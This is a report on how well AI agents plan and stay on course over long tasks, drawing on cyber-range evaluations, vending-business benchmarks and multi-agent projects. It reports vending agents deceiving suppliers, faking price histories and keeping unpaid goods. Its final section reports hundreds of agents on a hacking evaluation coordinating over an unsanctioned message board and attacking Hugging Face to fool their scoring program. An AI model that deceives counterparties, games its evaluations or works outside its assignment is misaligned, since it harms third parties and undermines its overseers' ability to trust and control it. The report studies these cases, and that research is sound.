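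Higher spending per attempt doesn't seem to explain GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.4. In OpenAI's April comparison, the scenario success rate rose 2.9-fold, from 9% to 26%, while the cost per success fell 2.7-fold. The cost per attempt therefore stayed about the same in dollars, though the number of tokens may have changed.

The most likely explanation is that better planning and recovery produced the first successes, perhaps with some help from the test set-up, and that skill and planning both contributed to Astra's. Irregular could test this by starting agents partway through a scenario with a correct record of the earlier steps. If an agent could finish each part this way but not the whole operation, it would be failing at planning or state tracking. If it still got stuck at the same step, it would be missing a skill. Separate path-level scores would also help, but Irregular's published results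 for these models don't include them.

### Scoring the difficulty of an operation

A scenario can be hard because its individual steps are hard or because an agent has to combine them. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes a scoring system that tries to account for both. Before any AI model attempts a scenario, its designers score how hard it would be for a human, usually from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are easy, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 hard, and 9 or above expert level.

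The designers first give each step a score for five capabilities: vulnerability research, exploit development, gathering intelligence, staying hidden and manipulating people. If the five scores are c₁ to c₅, the score for the step is:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. The capability with the highest score contributes most to a step's difficulty. A step that scores 3.0 on exploit development and 1.9 on staying hidden has a difficulty of 3.2, while a step that scores 3.0 on two capabilities has a difficulty of 3.7. Subtracting 4 stops capabilities that score zero from adding to the difficulty.

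The designers then combine the step scores, s₁ to sₙ, in the same way. They score planning once for the whole scenario and add a fifth of that score:

SOLVE+ = planning / 5 + ln[e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)]

Irregular's full name for the planning component is "Planning, Orchestration and Operational Diversity". It covers dividing up the goal, keeping track of what depends on what, and using a range of tools over the whole operation.

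For example, Irregular scores a ten-step exercise based on the publicly reported methods of APT29, a hacking group that many attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Midway through, the attacker has to judge whether the victim is worth more effort. The two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0, so every step would be easy as a separate challenge. Combining all ten gives about 4.56. The planning score is 4.2, and adding a fifth of it (0.84) brings the total to 5.4, which is medium difficulty.

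Most of the increase comes from the number of steps. Counting all ten steps instead of only the hardest adds about 1.2 points, and planning adds 0.84. The operation would still fall in the medium range if its planning score were zero.

### Is two points enough for planning?

Dividing by five means planning can add at most two points. Irregular calls this its best current estimate based on its data, but the post doesn't include the data.

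There is a reasonable case for capping how much planning adds to the score. Without a cap, a long series of trivial steps could score as highly as a single step that only a few experts could manage. People can also write down a plan and track what they have done, so an experienced attacker may find a ten-step operation much easier than finding an unknown flaw. The formula also already rates longer operations as harder, since ten steps rated 3.0 each come to 5.3 before planning is counted.

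Irregular considered combining the planning score with the others through the logarithmic formula instead. In the APT29 example, adding planning to the ten steps this way gives about 5.1, slightly less than the 5.4 that Irregular reports.

The choice of formula matters much more when easy steps require very difficult planning. If the same ten steps had a planning score of 9, Irregular's formula would give 6.4, a medium scenario, while the logarithmic formula would give 9.0, an expert one. An agent with strong skills and poor planning would do worst in this kind of operation, yet the two-point cap would make the operation look only moderately difficult.

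So the cap is plausible for estimating human difficulty but doubtful for predicting where AI agents will fail. SOLVE+ deliberately uses a human scale because difficulty for models is less established. Irregular could test the cap by comparing scenarios with similar step scores but different planning scores. If agents failed far more often when the planning score was high, a cap of two points would be too low for predicting their results. Outsiders can't do this because Irregular hasn't published SOLVE+ scores for its own scenarios.

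### A private benchmark

Irregular keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in training data. This is an advantage because a model that has read the solution to a public puzzle may be remembering it rather than planning. But nobody outside the company can check how realistic the scenarios are, or whether a model that failed one had a fair chance.

Irregular isn't independent of the companies whose models it tests. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes the company as a trusted partner to OpenAI and Anthropic, and all the scenario results above are for OpenAI models. There is no sign that this relationship distorted the scores. A developer that wants its models to look safe would not welcome the steep rise in scores, though one that wants them to look capable might.

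Mistakes in the test set-up are a more concrete concern. OpenAI has disclosed that a misconfigured environment at Irregular gave models access to the public internet during capture-the-flag tests that should have been isolated. These tests were separate from the scenarios, but the error shows why outside checks would be useful.

AISI's results aren't a fully independent check either. The Decoder reports that AISI built its advanced capture-the-flag tasks with Irregular and another security company. Two academic-style benchmarks that Irregular didn't design offer a more independent comparison, although both measure something rather different.

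### CAIBench and CTFExplorer

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) combined several kinds of security test. Models scored around 70% or more on most knowledge tests, but had only 20–40% success in attack-and-defence contests, where an agent has to protect its own systems while attacking an opponent's. The paper treats this as a gap between knowing about security and being able to act on that knowledge.

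This finding is weaker than it appears. Most of the knowledge tests are multiple-choice, so it compares answering questions with doing the work, not single skills with whole operations. The contest figures are also win rates, which depend on the opponent. GPT-5 won 40% of its matches, drew 40% and lost only 20%. Two equally good agents that often drew would both have low win rates, however well they planned.

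Other results in the same paper go against a simple composition gap. On Cybench, a set of separate capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 46%. On cyber ranges, where an agent usually has to combine several steps, they scored 60% and 50%. The ranges were probably easier, since many came from public collections of practice machines. Multi-step tests can therefore produce higher scores than single puzzles when the steps are simple enough, which is why a fair test of planning has to hold the difficulty of the steps constant. (Sanz-Gómez and colleagues work for Alias Robotics, which makes two of the models they tested.)

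*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026, first published in February) put 40 vulnerable web services in one environment. The agents had to find the services, decide which to attack and recognise when to give up on one. Gemini 3 Pro did best, finding 11 of the 40 flags, while the other five models found five to eight each. The agents usually submitted correct flags, so their main problem was finding enough of them.

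Rani and colleagues' test measures how well an agent divides its effort among 40 services, which is part of planning a real operation. But most of the services are unrelated, so an agent can fail on one and still solve the next. The main results also don't include the same models attempting the same services one at a time. Without that comparison, the low scores could reflect poor choices, hard puzzles or the fixed budget for each service.

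Two additional challenges in the paper come closer to a complete operation. An agent has to break into a public service, discover a hidden service behind it, and then reach that one too. Every model got started, but none collected more than two of the five flags. Most of the flags they missed required continuing into the hidden part of the network.

This matches the pattern Irregular saw in GPT-5.3-Codex, a sound start with little follow-through, but it is only modest support because it comes from two challenges and five flags. The OpenAI and Anthropic models in both papers date from 2025, so neither paper can confirm how much of the gap closed in 2026.

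## How far did agents get through simulated company networks in 2026?

AISI tested leading models on its own cyber ranges during 2026. In April, the best model finished a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. By December, AISI had reported that two newer models broke into a better-protected network in every run they completed.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones has about 20 computers in four subnets (separate sections of a network). AISI arranged the weaknesses in a sequence, so solving each step lets the agent reach the next. The agent starts with access to the network and finishes when it controls all of it. Nobody defends the network, and the agent isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company.

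In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run physical equipment. It has only seven steps, according to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, but Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

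In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts are too few to measure a modest improvement. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, chance would still have produced a gap as large as 3 completions versus 6 more than a third of the time. The first completions of Cooling Tower make it more likely that the newer version is better. The number of steps is also a poor guide to difficulty, since the newer version finished Cooling Tower, which has seven steps, less often than The Last Ones, which has 32.

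### Where a plan stops

Evaluators can summarise a set of runs by the average number of steps completed, the best run or the number of full completions. These three invented agents have the same average on a 32-step range but different problems.

| | Steps completed in ten runs | Average | Best run | Full completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 16 every time | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Agent B | Spread evenly from 7 to 25 | 16 | 25 | 0 |
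| Agent C | 12 in eight runs, 32 in two | 16 | 32 | 2 |

Agent A probably lacks a skill that step 17 requires, so retrying is unlikely to help. Agent B stops in a different place each time, which suggests that it makes occasional mistakes and fails to repair them. Agent C has trouble with step 13 but finishes whenever it gets past that step, so an attacker who could make several attempts would choose it.

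The best run shows which steps an agent can do at all. Agent B has completed each of the first 25 steps at least once, so its usual failure before step 25 isn't due to a complete lack of skill. But the best run tends to improve with more attempts, so comparisons are unfair if one model gets more tries. AISI ran Claude Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones 15 times with up to 10 million tokens, but only five times with up to 100 million.

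Of the three measures, only full completion shows whether the agent reached its goal, but it doesn't count partial progress.

Mythos Preview's ten runs in April covered about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of them, so the seven failed runs completed about 18 steps each on average, only slightly more than Opus 4.6 did.

If every step had carried the same risk of failure, an agent that finished 30% of its runs would have completed only about 12 steps in a typical failed run. Mythos Preview seems to have failed later than that, perhaps because the later steps were harder or because some runs ran out of tokens. With only seven failed runs, the difference could also be due to chance.

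The token budget affects where runs end. AISI studied seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that progress grew log-linearly with computation, with no plateau. Each tenfold increase in the budget therefore adds roughly the same amount of progress. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens gained an agent four steps, going to 100 million would gain it about four more. An agent on such a curve hasn't reached a fixed point where its plan breaks down, though each further step takes more tokens than the last.

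AISI's results show the same gap between separate tasks and whole operations that Irregular found. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes AISI's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed at the level of Claude Opus 4.5 on separate cyber tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. As in Irregular's tests, the cause could be weaker planning or a missing skill.

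GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones in that comparison, ahead of Claude Mythos 5. It did much worse on AISI's next range.

### Zero Energy

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no route built in by its designers. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range tests whether a model can find its own way through a network that security specialists have reviewed. The agent has to decide what is worth investigating without knowing whether a given path leads to the goal.

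AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with SpecterOps, a US security company. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The network's protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software on each machine that looks for attacks. The agents started with network access but no company account, and were told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

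GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6 Astra was 42.6 hours and $429. (These are the agents' own running times, so they aren't comparable with the 20 hours that AISI estimates a person would need for The Last Ones.)

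An agent with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 of 12 runs about one time in 20, so a perfect record over 12 runs doesn't prove that the model never fails. The figure for GPT-6 Astra also excludes unfinished runs, and its true success rate would be lower if the agent was stuck in any of them. But even 78% would be a large improvement on the 30% that the best model achieved on an easier range in April.

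A larger token budget probably isn't the main reason. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used fewer tokens than the 100 million AISI allowed per attempt in April on a network with much weaker security.

It is harder to know how much of the improvement came from planning. Irregular's tests had already shown that Astra was far better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws in real software, and Zero Energy requires both that skill and the ability to organise a long search. The range also has no intended route, so AISI can't place Sol's failures on a list of 32 steps. It could still record which sections of the network an agent reached, but an agent can make a lot of progress in learning how a system works before it gains access to anything.

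### What the models did when they were stuck

AISI's observations of the runs are more direct evidence about recovery. When the Astra models encountered a protected service, they formed hypotheses about how it worked and designed experiments to test them. They also combined what they had learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour in its earlier ranges.

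Testing hypotheses about why a tool fails is nearly the opposite of rerunning it until the budget is gone, because the agent learns something even from a failed test if it records the result. The agent in the database example also had to repair a tool when the conversion tool disappeared. Here, though, the agents had to diagnose the problem themselves, with no substitute tool listed and no message suggesting another route.

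These descriptions don't give a recovery rate. They leave out how many obstacles the agents met, how often their first idea failed and how much time they wasted. Two agents that both finish every run could differ a lot in those respects, as the gap between 15.4 and 42.6 hours suggests. The slower model may have recovered less efficiently, or it may have worked more slowly throughout.

### How hard was the network?

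Zero Energy was easier than AISI intended because the range's misconfigured router let agents reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer computers. An agent that took this route could skip a whole stage of the operation, so its success doesn't show that it could have completed that stage.

Real networks contain mistakes too, and noticing one the designers missed is part of what the range was meant to test. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on the same range, so the extra access didn't make success easy, but the network was still less secure than its design suggests.

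Several other conditions favoured the agents. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so it says the results don't reflect how the models perform in public use. It also turned off one set of Windows protections because they didn't work well on its simulated machines. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Most importantly for planning, the range had automatic protection software but no security team, human or AI, to investigate and respond to alerts.

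The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in real companies. A large, untidy network has more dead ends for an agent to waste time on, but it may also have more weaknesses, so these differences don't all make a range easier than a real network.

AISI points out that a better scaffold, a larger budget or human guidance could also have improved the results.

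AISI's result is compatible with Irregular's September finding that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. An attacker that can't defeat one well-protected program may still get through a network by finding its weakest part or combining several small weaknesses. "Hardened" also covers a wide range of security, and Zero Energy had gaps that its designers hadn't planned.

### AgentCyberRange

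Models available a few months earlier looked less impressive on a different set of ranges. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, June 2026) tested six agents on eight networks with 156 computers in total. Agents started from one entry point and tried to take over as much of the network as possible.

The best agent, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex tool, completed 31.7% of these tasks on average. Claude Opus 4.7 was second with 15.0%, excluding 12 runs that it refused to continue for safety reasons. These percentages measure partial progress, so they are more comparable to the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones than to the number of full completions.

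The same agent often got further in some runs than in others. In one attempt, GPT-5.5 used a ready-made tool against a server and failed, but in another it wrote its own program and succeeded. GPT-5.5's score rose from 31.7% to 43.9% when Liu and colleagues counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded in any of three runs.

Repeated attempts helped, but perhaps less than expected. If GPT-5.5 had had the same independent 31.7% chance on every task in every run, it would have solved about 68% of tasks at least once in three runs. The actual figure is much closer to 31.7%, the score of an agent that solves the same tasks every time. Results varied a lot between runs, but most of the unsolved tasks seem to have been consistently hard for the agent.

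Liu and colleagues found two common planning problems in failed runs. Agents spent many steps on computers that led nowhere, which was an easy mistake because 113 of the 156 computers weren't part of any intended route. An experienced tester would use clues about each machine to decide which to try first, but the agents often didn't.

Agents were also poor at using one success to achieve the next. In one network, the intended route had four stages, starting with the company's internal wiki. Agents got into the wiki but didn't search it systematically for information about other systems, so they missed the rest of the route.

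The researchers then gave agents a map of the network and details of its weaknesses, and GPT-5.5's success rate rose to 46.3%. Not knowing where to look therefore explains some of the failures, but even with this information GPT-5.5 failed more than half the tasks. It may have lacked the skill to exploit the weaknesses, failed to connect them, or run out of time.

Lack of time may well explain some failures, because each run was limited to two hours and 500 steps. GPT-5.5's runs averaged 85 minutes and those of GLM-5.1, an open-weight model, averaged 111, so the limit probably cut some runs short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took more than five hours and would have counted as a failure under Liu and colleagues' time limit.

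### Adding a defender

Some of Liu and colleagues' networks had active defenses. When antivirus software removed an agent's file, the agent could often adapt and regain access. But agents also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, which has no consequences for them on a range where nobody reads the logs.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, April 2026) tested an attacking agent, Claude Opus 4.6, on the same networks with and without AI defenders. The defenders could watch for intrusions, change passwords, block traffic and isolate computers during the attack.

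The table shows how many flags the attacker captured in 60 minutes on two of the networks.

| Defence | Network of 6 computers | Network of 30 computers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One defender on one computer | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| A separate defender on every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One defender controlling every computer | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The researchers also used two more realistic networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. On the military network, the attacker took over all 16 computers without a defender and none when an AI defended them. On the company network, the attacker took over 45% fewer computers and was about three times slower when the AI defender was present.

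Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the defences cut the attacker's success to between 0 and 55%, but that range describes only the best defence on each network. A single defender on one computer still let the attacker capture 60–70% of the flags, and on the larger network it made almost no difference.

The quality of the defender mattered too. On the company network, a smaller model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times faster than Opus 4.6 had as defender. It then failed to change passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, as many as with no defender at all. (Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini.)

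Defending a network is also a long task whose steps depend on earlier ones, so defenders can make planning mistakes too. On the 30-computer network, one defender locked itself out by taking two sensible steps in the wrong order. It blocked all traffic to its machine before making an exception for itself.

### A locked door or a moving obstacle?

Much of the defenders' success came from securing the network early, so the zeros in the table don't prove that the attacker couldn't cope with an opponent that reacts. On the small network, the defender with control of every computer had protected all six within three minutes, while the attacker without opposition needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag. After the network was secured, the attacker mostly faced fixed defenses that were absent from the undefended test.

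The defenders also had big advantages. They knew the network's layout and had administrators' passwords. On the CYBER RANGES networks, they also started 30 minutes before the attacker. On the 30-computer network, the successful defenders made every server unreachable. A real company would find that hard to accept, since its staff and customers need the servers, but the score counted only what the attacker captured.

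The one-defender test on the small network is a better example of recovery, because Opus 4.6 found another route when one existed, at least in a simple network. The defender secured the web server that the attacker, Opus 4.6, would normally have used first. The attacker switched to an identical, undefended server and captured four of the six flags, though its first flag took 53 minutes instead of 29.

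Researchers could run the attack twice on a network that a defender had secured in advance, once with the defender inactive and once with it responding throughout. Because the preparation would be the same, any difference in the results would come from the defender's responses.

There is good reason to expect agents to perform differently on a defended network than on a static range. On a static range, facts that the agent has learned stay true unless the agent changes something. If it records that a password works, it can rely on that note ten hours later. A defender may change the password at any time and make the note out of date, so the agent also has to remember when it last checked a fact and decide whether to check again.

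Failures also become harder to interpret when a defender is present. If a connection stops working on a static range, the agent can assume that it made a mistake or a tool broke, so trying again is sensible. On a defended network, the connection may have stopped because somebody noticed the agent, and trying again may give away its position.

Mistakes that an agent can repair also matter more when a network is defended. Suppose two agents can both finish an undefended range every time, but one takes 100 actions and the other takes 1,000 because it makes and repairs more mistakes. They would get the same score on that range. If each action had a 0.5% chance of alerting a defender who removes the agent for good, the first agent would succeed about 61% of the time and the second less than 1%.

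This matters for Zero Energy, where the models succeeded partly by experimenting for many hours, which would have given a security team many chances to notice them. Whether the team would have noticed depends on how visible the experiments were and how quickly it responded, and the range tested neither. The agents also had no reason to be discreet, and might have behaved differently if they had expected someone to react.

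Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that ranges with AI defenders will stay difficult as models improve, because the same improvements help both sides. That is plausible inside a range, where researchers can give the defender full control, but less certain in real companies. According to Alexander Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Dave Chismon of the NCSC warned in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

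The attacker in these experiments, Opus 4.6, was also much weaker than the models that solved Zero Energy. It completed an average of half the steps on The Last Ones, a range with no defenders and a planted attack route. Its failure against active defenders in April is therefore weak evidence about how GPT-6.2 Astra would do against them.

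## Do agents stay on course over days or weeks?

On Zero Energy, agents worked for up to two days towards one clearly defined result. But much long work, such as running a shop, requires deciding every day what to do next, and it may take weeks to learn whether a decision was good.

In 2025, agents doing this kind of work often failed. In 2026, teams of agents finished two very large projects, one lasting 11 days and the other two weeks. But software could check most of the work in both projects, so they may be weak evidence of how well agents would run a shop.

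### The delivery that hadn't arrived

Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and a simulated vending machine. The agent had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices, collect the cash and pay a $2 daily fee. The jobs were individually easy, but the agent had to keep doing them for months of simulated time. A typical run used about 25 million tokens. The model could see only the latest 30,000, but it could write notes for itself.

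Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and scored it on cash plus the value of unsold stock. One person also tried the task for five hours.

| | Average score | Worst run | Average items sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

Most of the collapses began the same way. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed the goods had arrived, tried to load them into the machine and got an error, because they would not arrive until later that day. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon.

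The agents tried to solve a problem that didn't exist. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent its supplier daily legal threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so nothing happened for roughly the last 1,300 messages of the run.

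These agents first failed to track state, and then rarely recovered. One Gemini 2.0 Flash agent that had declared its business dead noticed, more than 800 messages later, that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to load the machine. It tried again and made some sales.

A full context window doesn't seem to explain the collapses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its visible history reached the 30,000-token limit. Across the averages for nine models, the correlation between the day the history reached the limit and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Nine data points are weak evidence, but GPT-4o mini also did worse when Backlund and Petersson let it see more of its history.

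### What a bank balance measures

Money is a reasonable measure of coherence because the shop earns only while the agent keeps doing its job. If the agent forgets to restock, sales stop and the fee continues. But the balance also depends on how well the agent chooses products, sets prices and haggles. Suppose one agent makes $50 a day for 300 days, and another makes $100 a day for 150 days and then stops doing its job. Both earn $15,000, so the total doesn't show which agent stayed on course.

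Under the 2025 scoring, an agent that gave up could rank above one that kept selling. The agent that contacted the FBI still had $476 of its $500, while GPT-4o sold hundreds of items and averaged $335. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer vending benchmark, cites other benchmarks that also score separate parts of the business or trace gains and losses to particular actions.

Andon Labs has since replaced the original test with *Vending-Bench 2*, which lasts a simulated year and scores agents only on their final bank balance. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the new version adds suppliers that act against the agent's interests, deliveries that fail and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had made just over $8,000. By September, GPT-6 Astra led Andon Labs' leaderboard with an average of $15,515 (± $1,074) over five runs.

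That narrow margin is better evidence of coherence than the average is. If one of the five runs had collapsed early and ended with almost nothing, the margin would have been more than three times as wide. No Astra run can have finished below about $10,000, whether the $1,074 is a standard deviation or a standard error. So none of Astra's five simulated years had the kind of early collapse that was common in 2025, even though the new version has more obstacles.

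Astra still made only about a quarter of the $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, though nobody has earned that much. Since Astra traded all year, it probably fell short because it lacked business skill rather than coherence.

An agent that stays on course may also act dishonestly. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that all three models deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol, which averaged $14,428, kept goods it hadn't paid for. Opus 5.5 made up price histories. Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which is coherent behaviour even though it is deceptive.

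A capable model can also score badly without losing its plan. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on an Andon Labs post, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. It had recognised the test and remembered details of the original paper. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business, and it took customer complaints for exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it didn't get wholesale prices. Fable's suspicions were partly justified, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and refund demands, but its score mostly reflects timid trading.

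### Real shops and open-ended goals

Anthropic and Andon Labs also had an AI agent run a small, real shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent in this first phase of Project Vend, which Anthropic made public in June 2025, was a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet called Claudius. It was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests. But Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that it lost money, claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer, and let mischievous employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

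Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius to run a vending business, but it saw clear ways to fix most of the failures with a better set-up or better models. Only the blazer episode looks much like an agent losing track of its situation. An agent that sells cubes below cost because a customer was persuasive may understand its situation but have poor business judgment.

For the second phase, Anthropic gave the shop newer models and better tools. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reported in December 2025 that the shop had become profitable, although people could still manipulate the agent and it still ran into legal problems. Anthropic changed the models and tools together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the profit.

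A similar kiosk at the Wall Street Journal failed even though a second agent acted as its chief executive. Futurism reports that the business started with $1,000 and was ruined by purchases including a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a newer Andon Labs test, agents think up their own businesses and run them in the real world. In early December 2026, the ventures listed included eight that had made between zero and four sales each and were losing money. One that sold funeral programmes had lost $503. Most new businesses lose money at first, so this is weak evidence about planning, but it is a reason not to treat simulated profits as a forecast of real ones.

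The AI Village gives agents a wider range of goals. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and all of them share a group chat. AI Digest's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that agents pursued 16 goals over nine months, each lasting 20 to 80 hours, and that 19 models have taken part. These numbers measure effort rather than success, because goals such as raising money for charity have no natural threshold for success.

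In November 2025, AI Digest had the agents work for 11 days on creating a popular daily puzzle game. They spent most of that time on deployment bugs and login problems instead of making the game popular, according to an AI-written summary that AI Digest warns may contain mistakes. In another case, Gemini 3 Pro was told to empty its inbox and archived every email at once. A program that counted the remaining emails would have marked this as a success.

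### Two weeks on a compiler

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a compiler from scratch. A compiler turns code that people write into a program that a computer can run. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that the agents worked for two weeks at a cost of just under $20,000. Their 100,000-line compiler could build the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

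The agents worked in nearly 2,000 separate sessions, each of which began with an empty context, so no single agent had to stay on course for two weeks. Even if all 16 agents ran without a break, the average session lasted less than three hours. At the start of a session, an agent read the progress files that earlier agents had left, which served as the project's memory, and claimed a task by writing its name in a shared folder.

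Carlini let the agents choose their own tasks, but put a lot of work into the tests they used to check their progress. When new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic tests. Compiling the Linux kernel was a bigger problem, because all the agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel with GCC, an established compiler, and only the remaining files with the agents' compiler. A failure now pointed to a small group of files, so the agents could work on different bugs.

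So a person, not an agent, found the way around the largest obstacle. The compiler still needed GCC for one stage of booting Linux on some computers. Carlini tried hard to fix this and other weaknesses but had limited success, and he thought the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model could do.

### Eleven days on a proof

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents rewrote a version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The finished Lean proof has about 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines.

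Several earlier attempts failed. Anthropic says the agents had some early success but "quickly lost track of the project's state" and stopped working together effectively. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers including members of Columbia University's DAPLab (2026). Prove2Me keeps all the statements in one tree, which records what each theorem depends on and what remains to be proved, so an agent could decide which theorem to attempt next without remembering thousands of them. PentestGPT's task tree uses much the same idea on a far smaller scale.

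Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day log, reports that people suggested priorities and offered encouragement but wrote no mathematics, and that the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. But the agents were following a published proof and adapted 106 files from earlier projects, so they already knew the general route. Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to do the same job, thinks we learn nothing new about mathematics from the result but a great deal about what computer formalisation can do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

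The agents still had a lot of planning to do. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't detect that an unproved statement is false or useless, so the agents checked each other's statements before working on them. On the ninth day, they found a false statement, corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it, all in under three hours. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma, but another found a counterexample before any agent had tried to prove the lemma.

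They were worse at predicting how long things would take. On the fifth morning, their shared plan allowed one to three more weeks to finish one major part of the proof, but they finished that part the same evening.

They were also careful about false completion, at least in the published log. When a colleague asked whether the whole theorem was done, an agent explained that the platform had checked each piece separately and that an independent check of the whole was still to come. (Claude chose most of the excerpts in the log, so they aren't a fair sample of how the agents behaved.)

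Anthropic also reports a smaller project on the same platform, in which agents running on three personal subscriptions formalised another well-known theorem in three days.

### Five days in pursuit of a test score

The longest joint effort by agents in July 2026 was unplanned. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

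The agents were trying to pass the evaluation. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, as in some of the runs behind AISI's July incident, and they began looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they could produce the answers. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them, so they wanted to find out how it worked and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

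The attack began on 11 July, more than two days after the first message on the board. By then the agents were several steps away from their original tasks, but each step was still meant to get a pass. They remembered what they were doing and recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

The aim also outlasted individual agents, because newcomers could read what others had found and take over the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others with little budget left agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help other agents. Activity fell on 12 July, when a large share of the runs ended. By then, the attack had produced little useful information about the scoring.

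The agents never found a general way to fool the scoring program in the period METR studied. OpenAI hadn't included the check they were trying to evade, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had. Hundreds of agents spent days on a well-coordinated plan based on a false assumption. The vending agents of 2025 had made the same kind of mistake about a delivery, but these agents stayed organised while acting on theirs.

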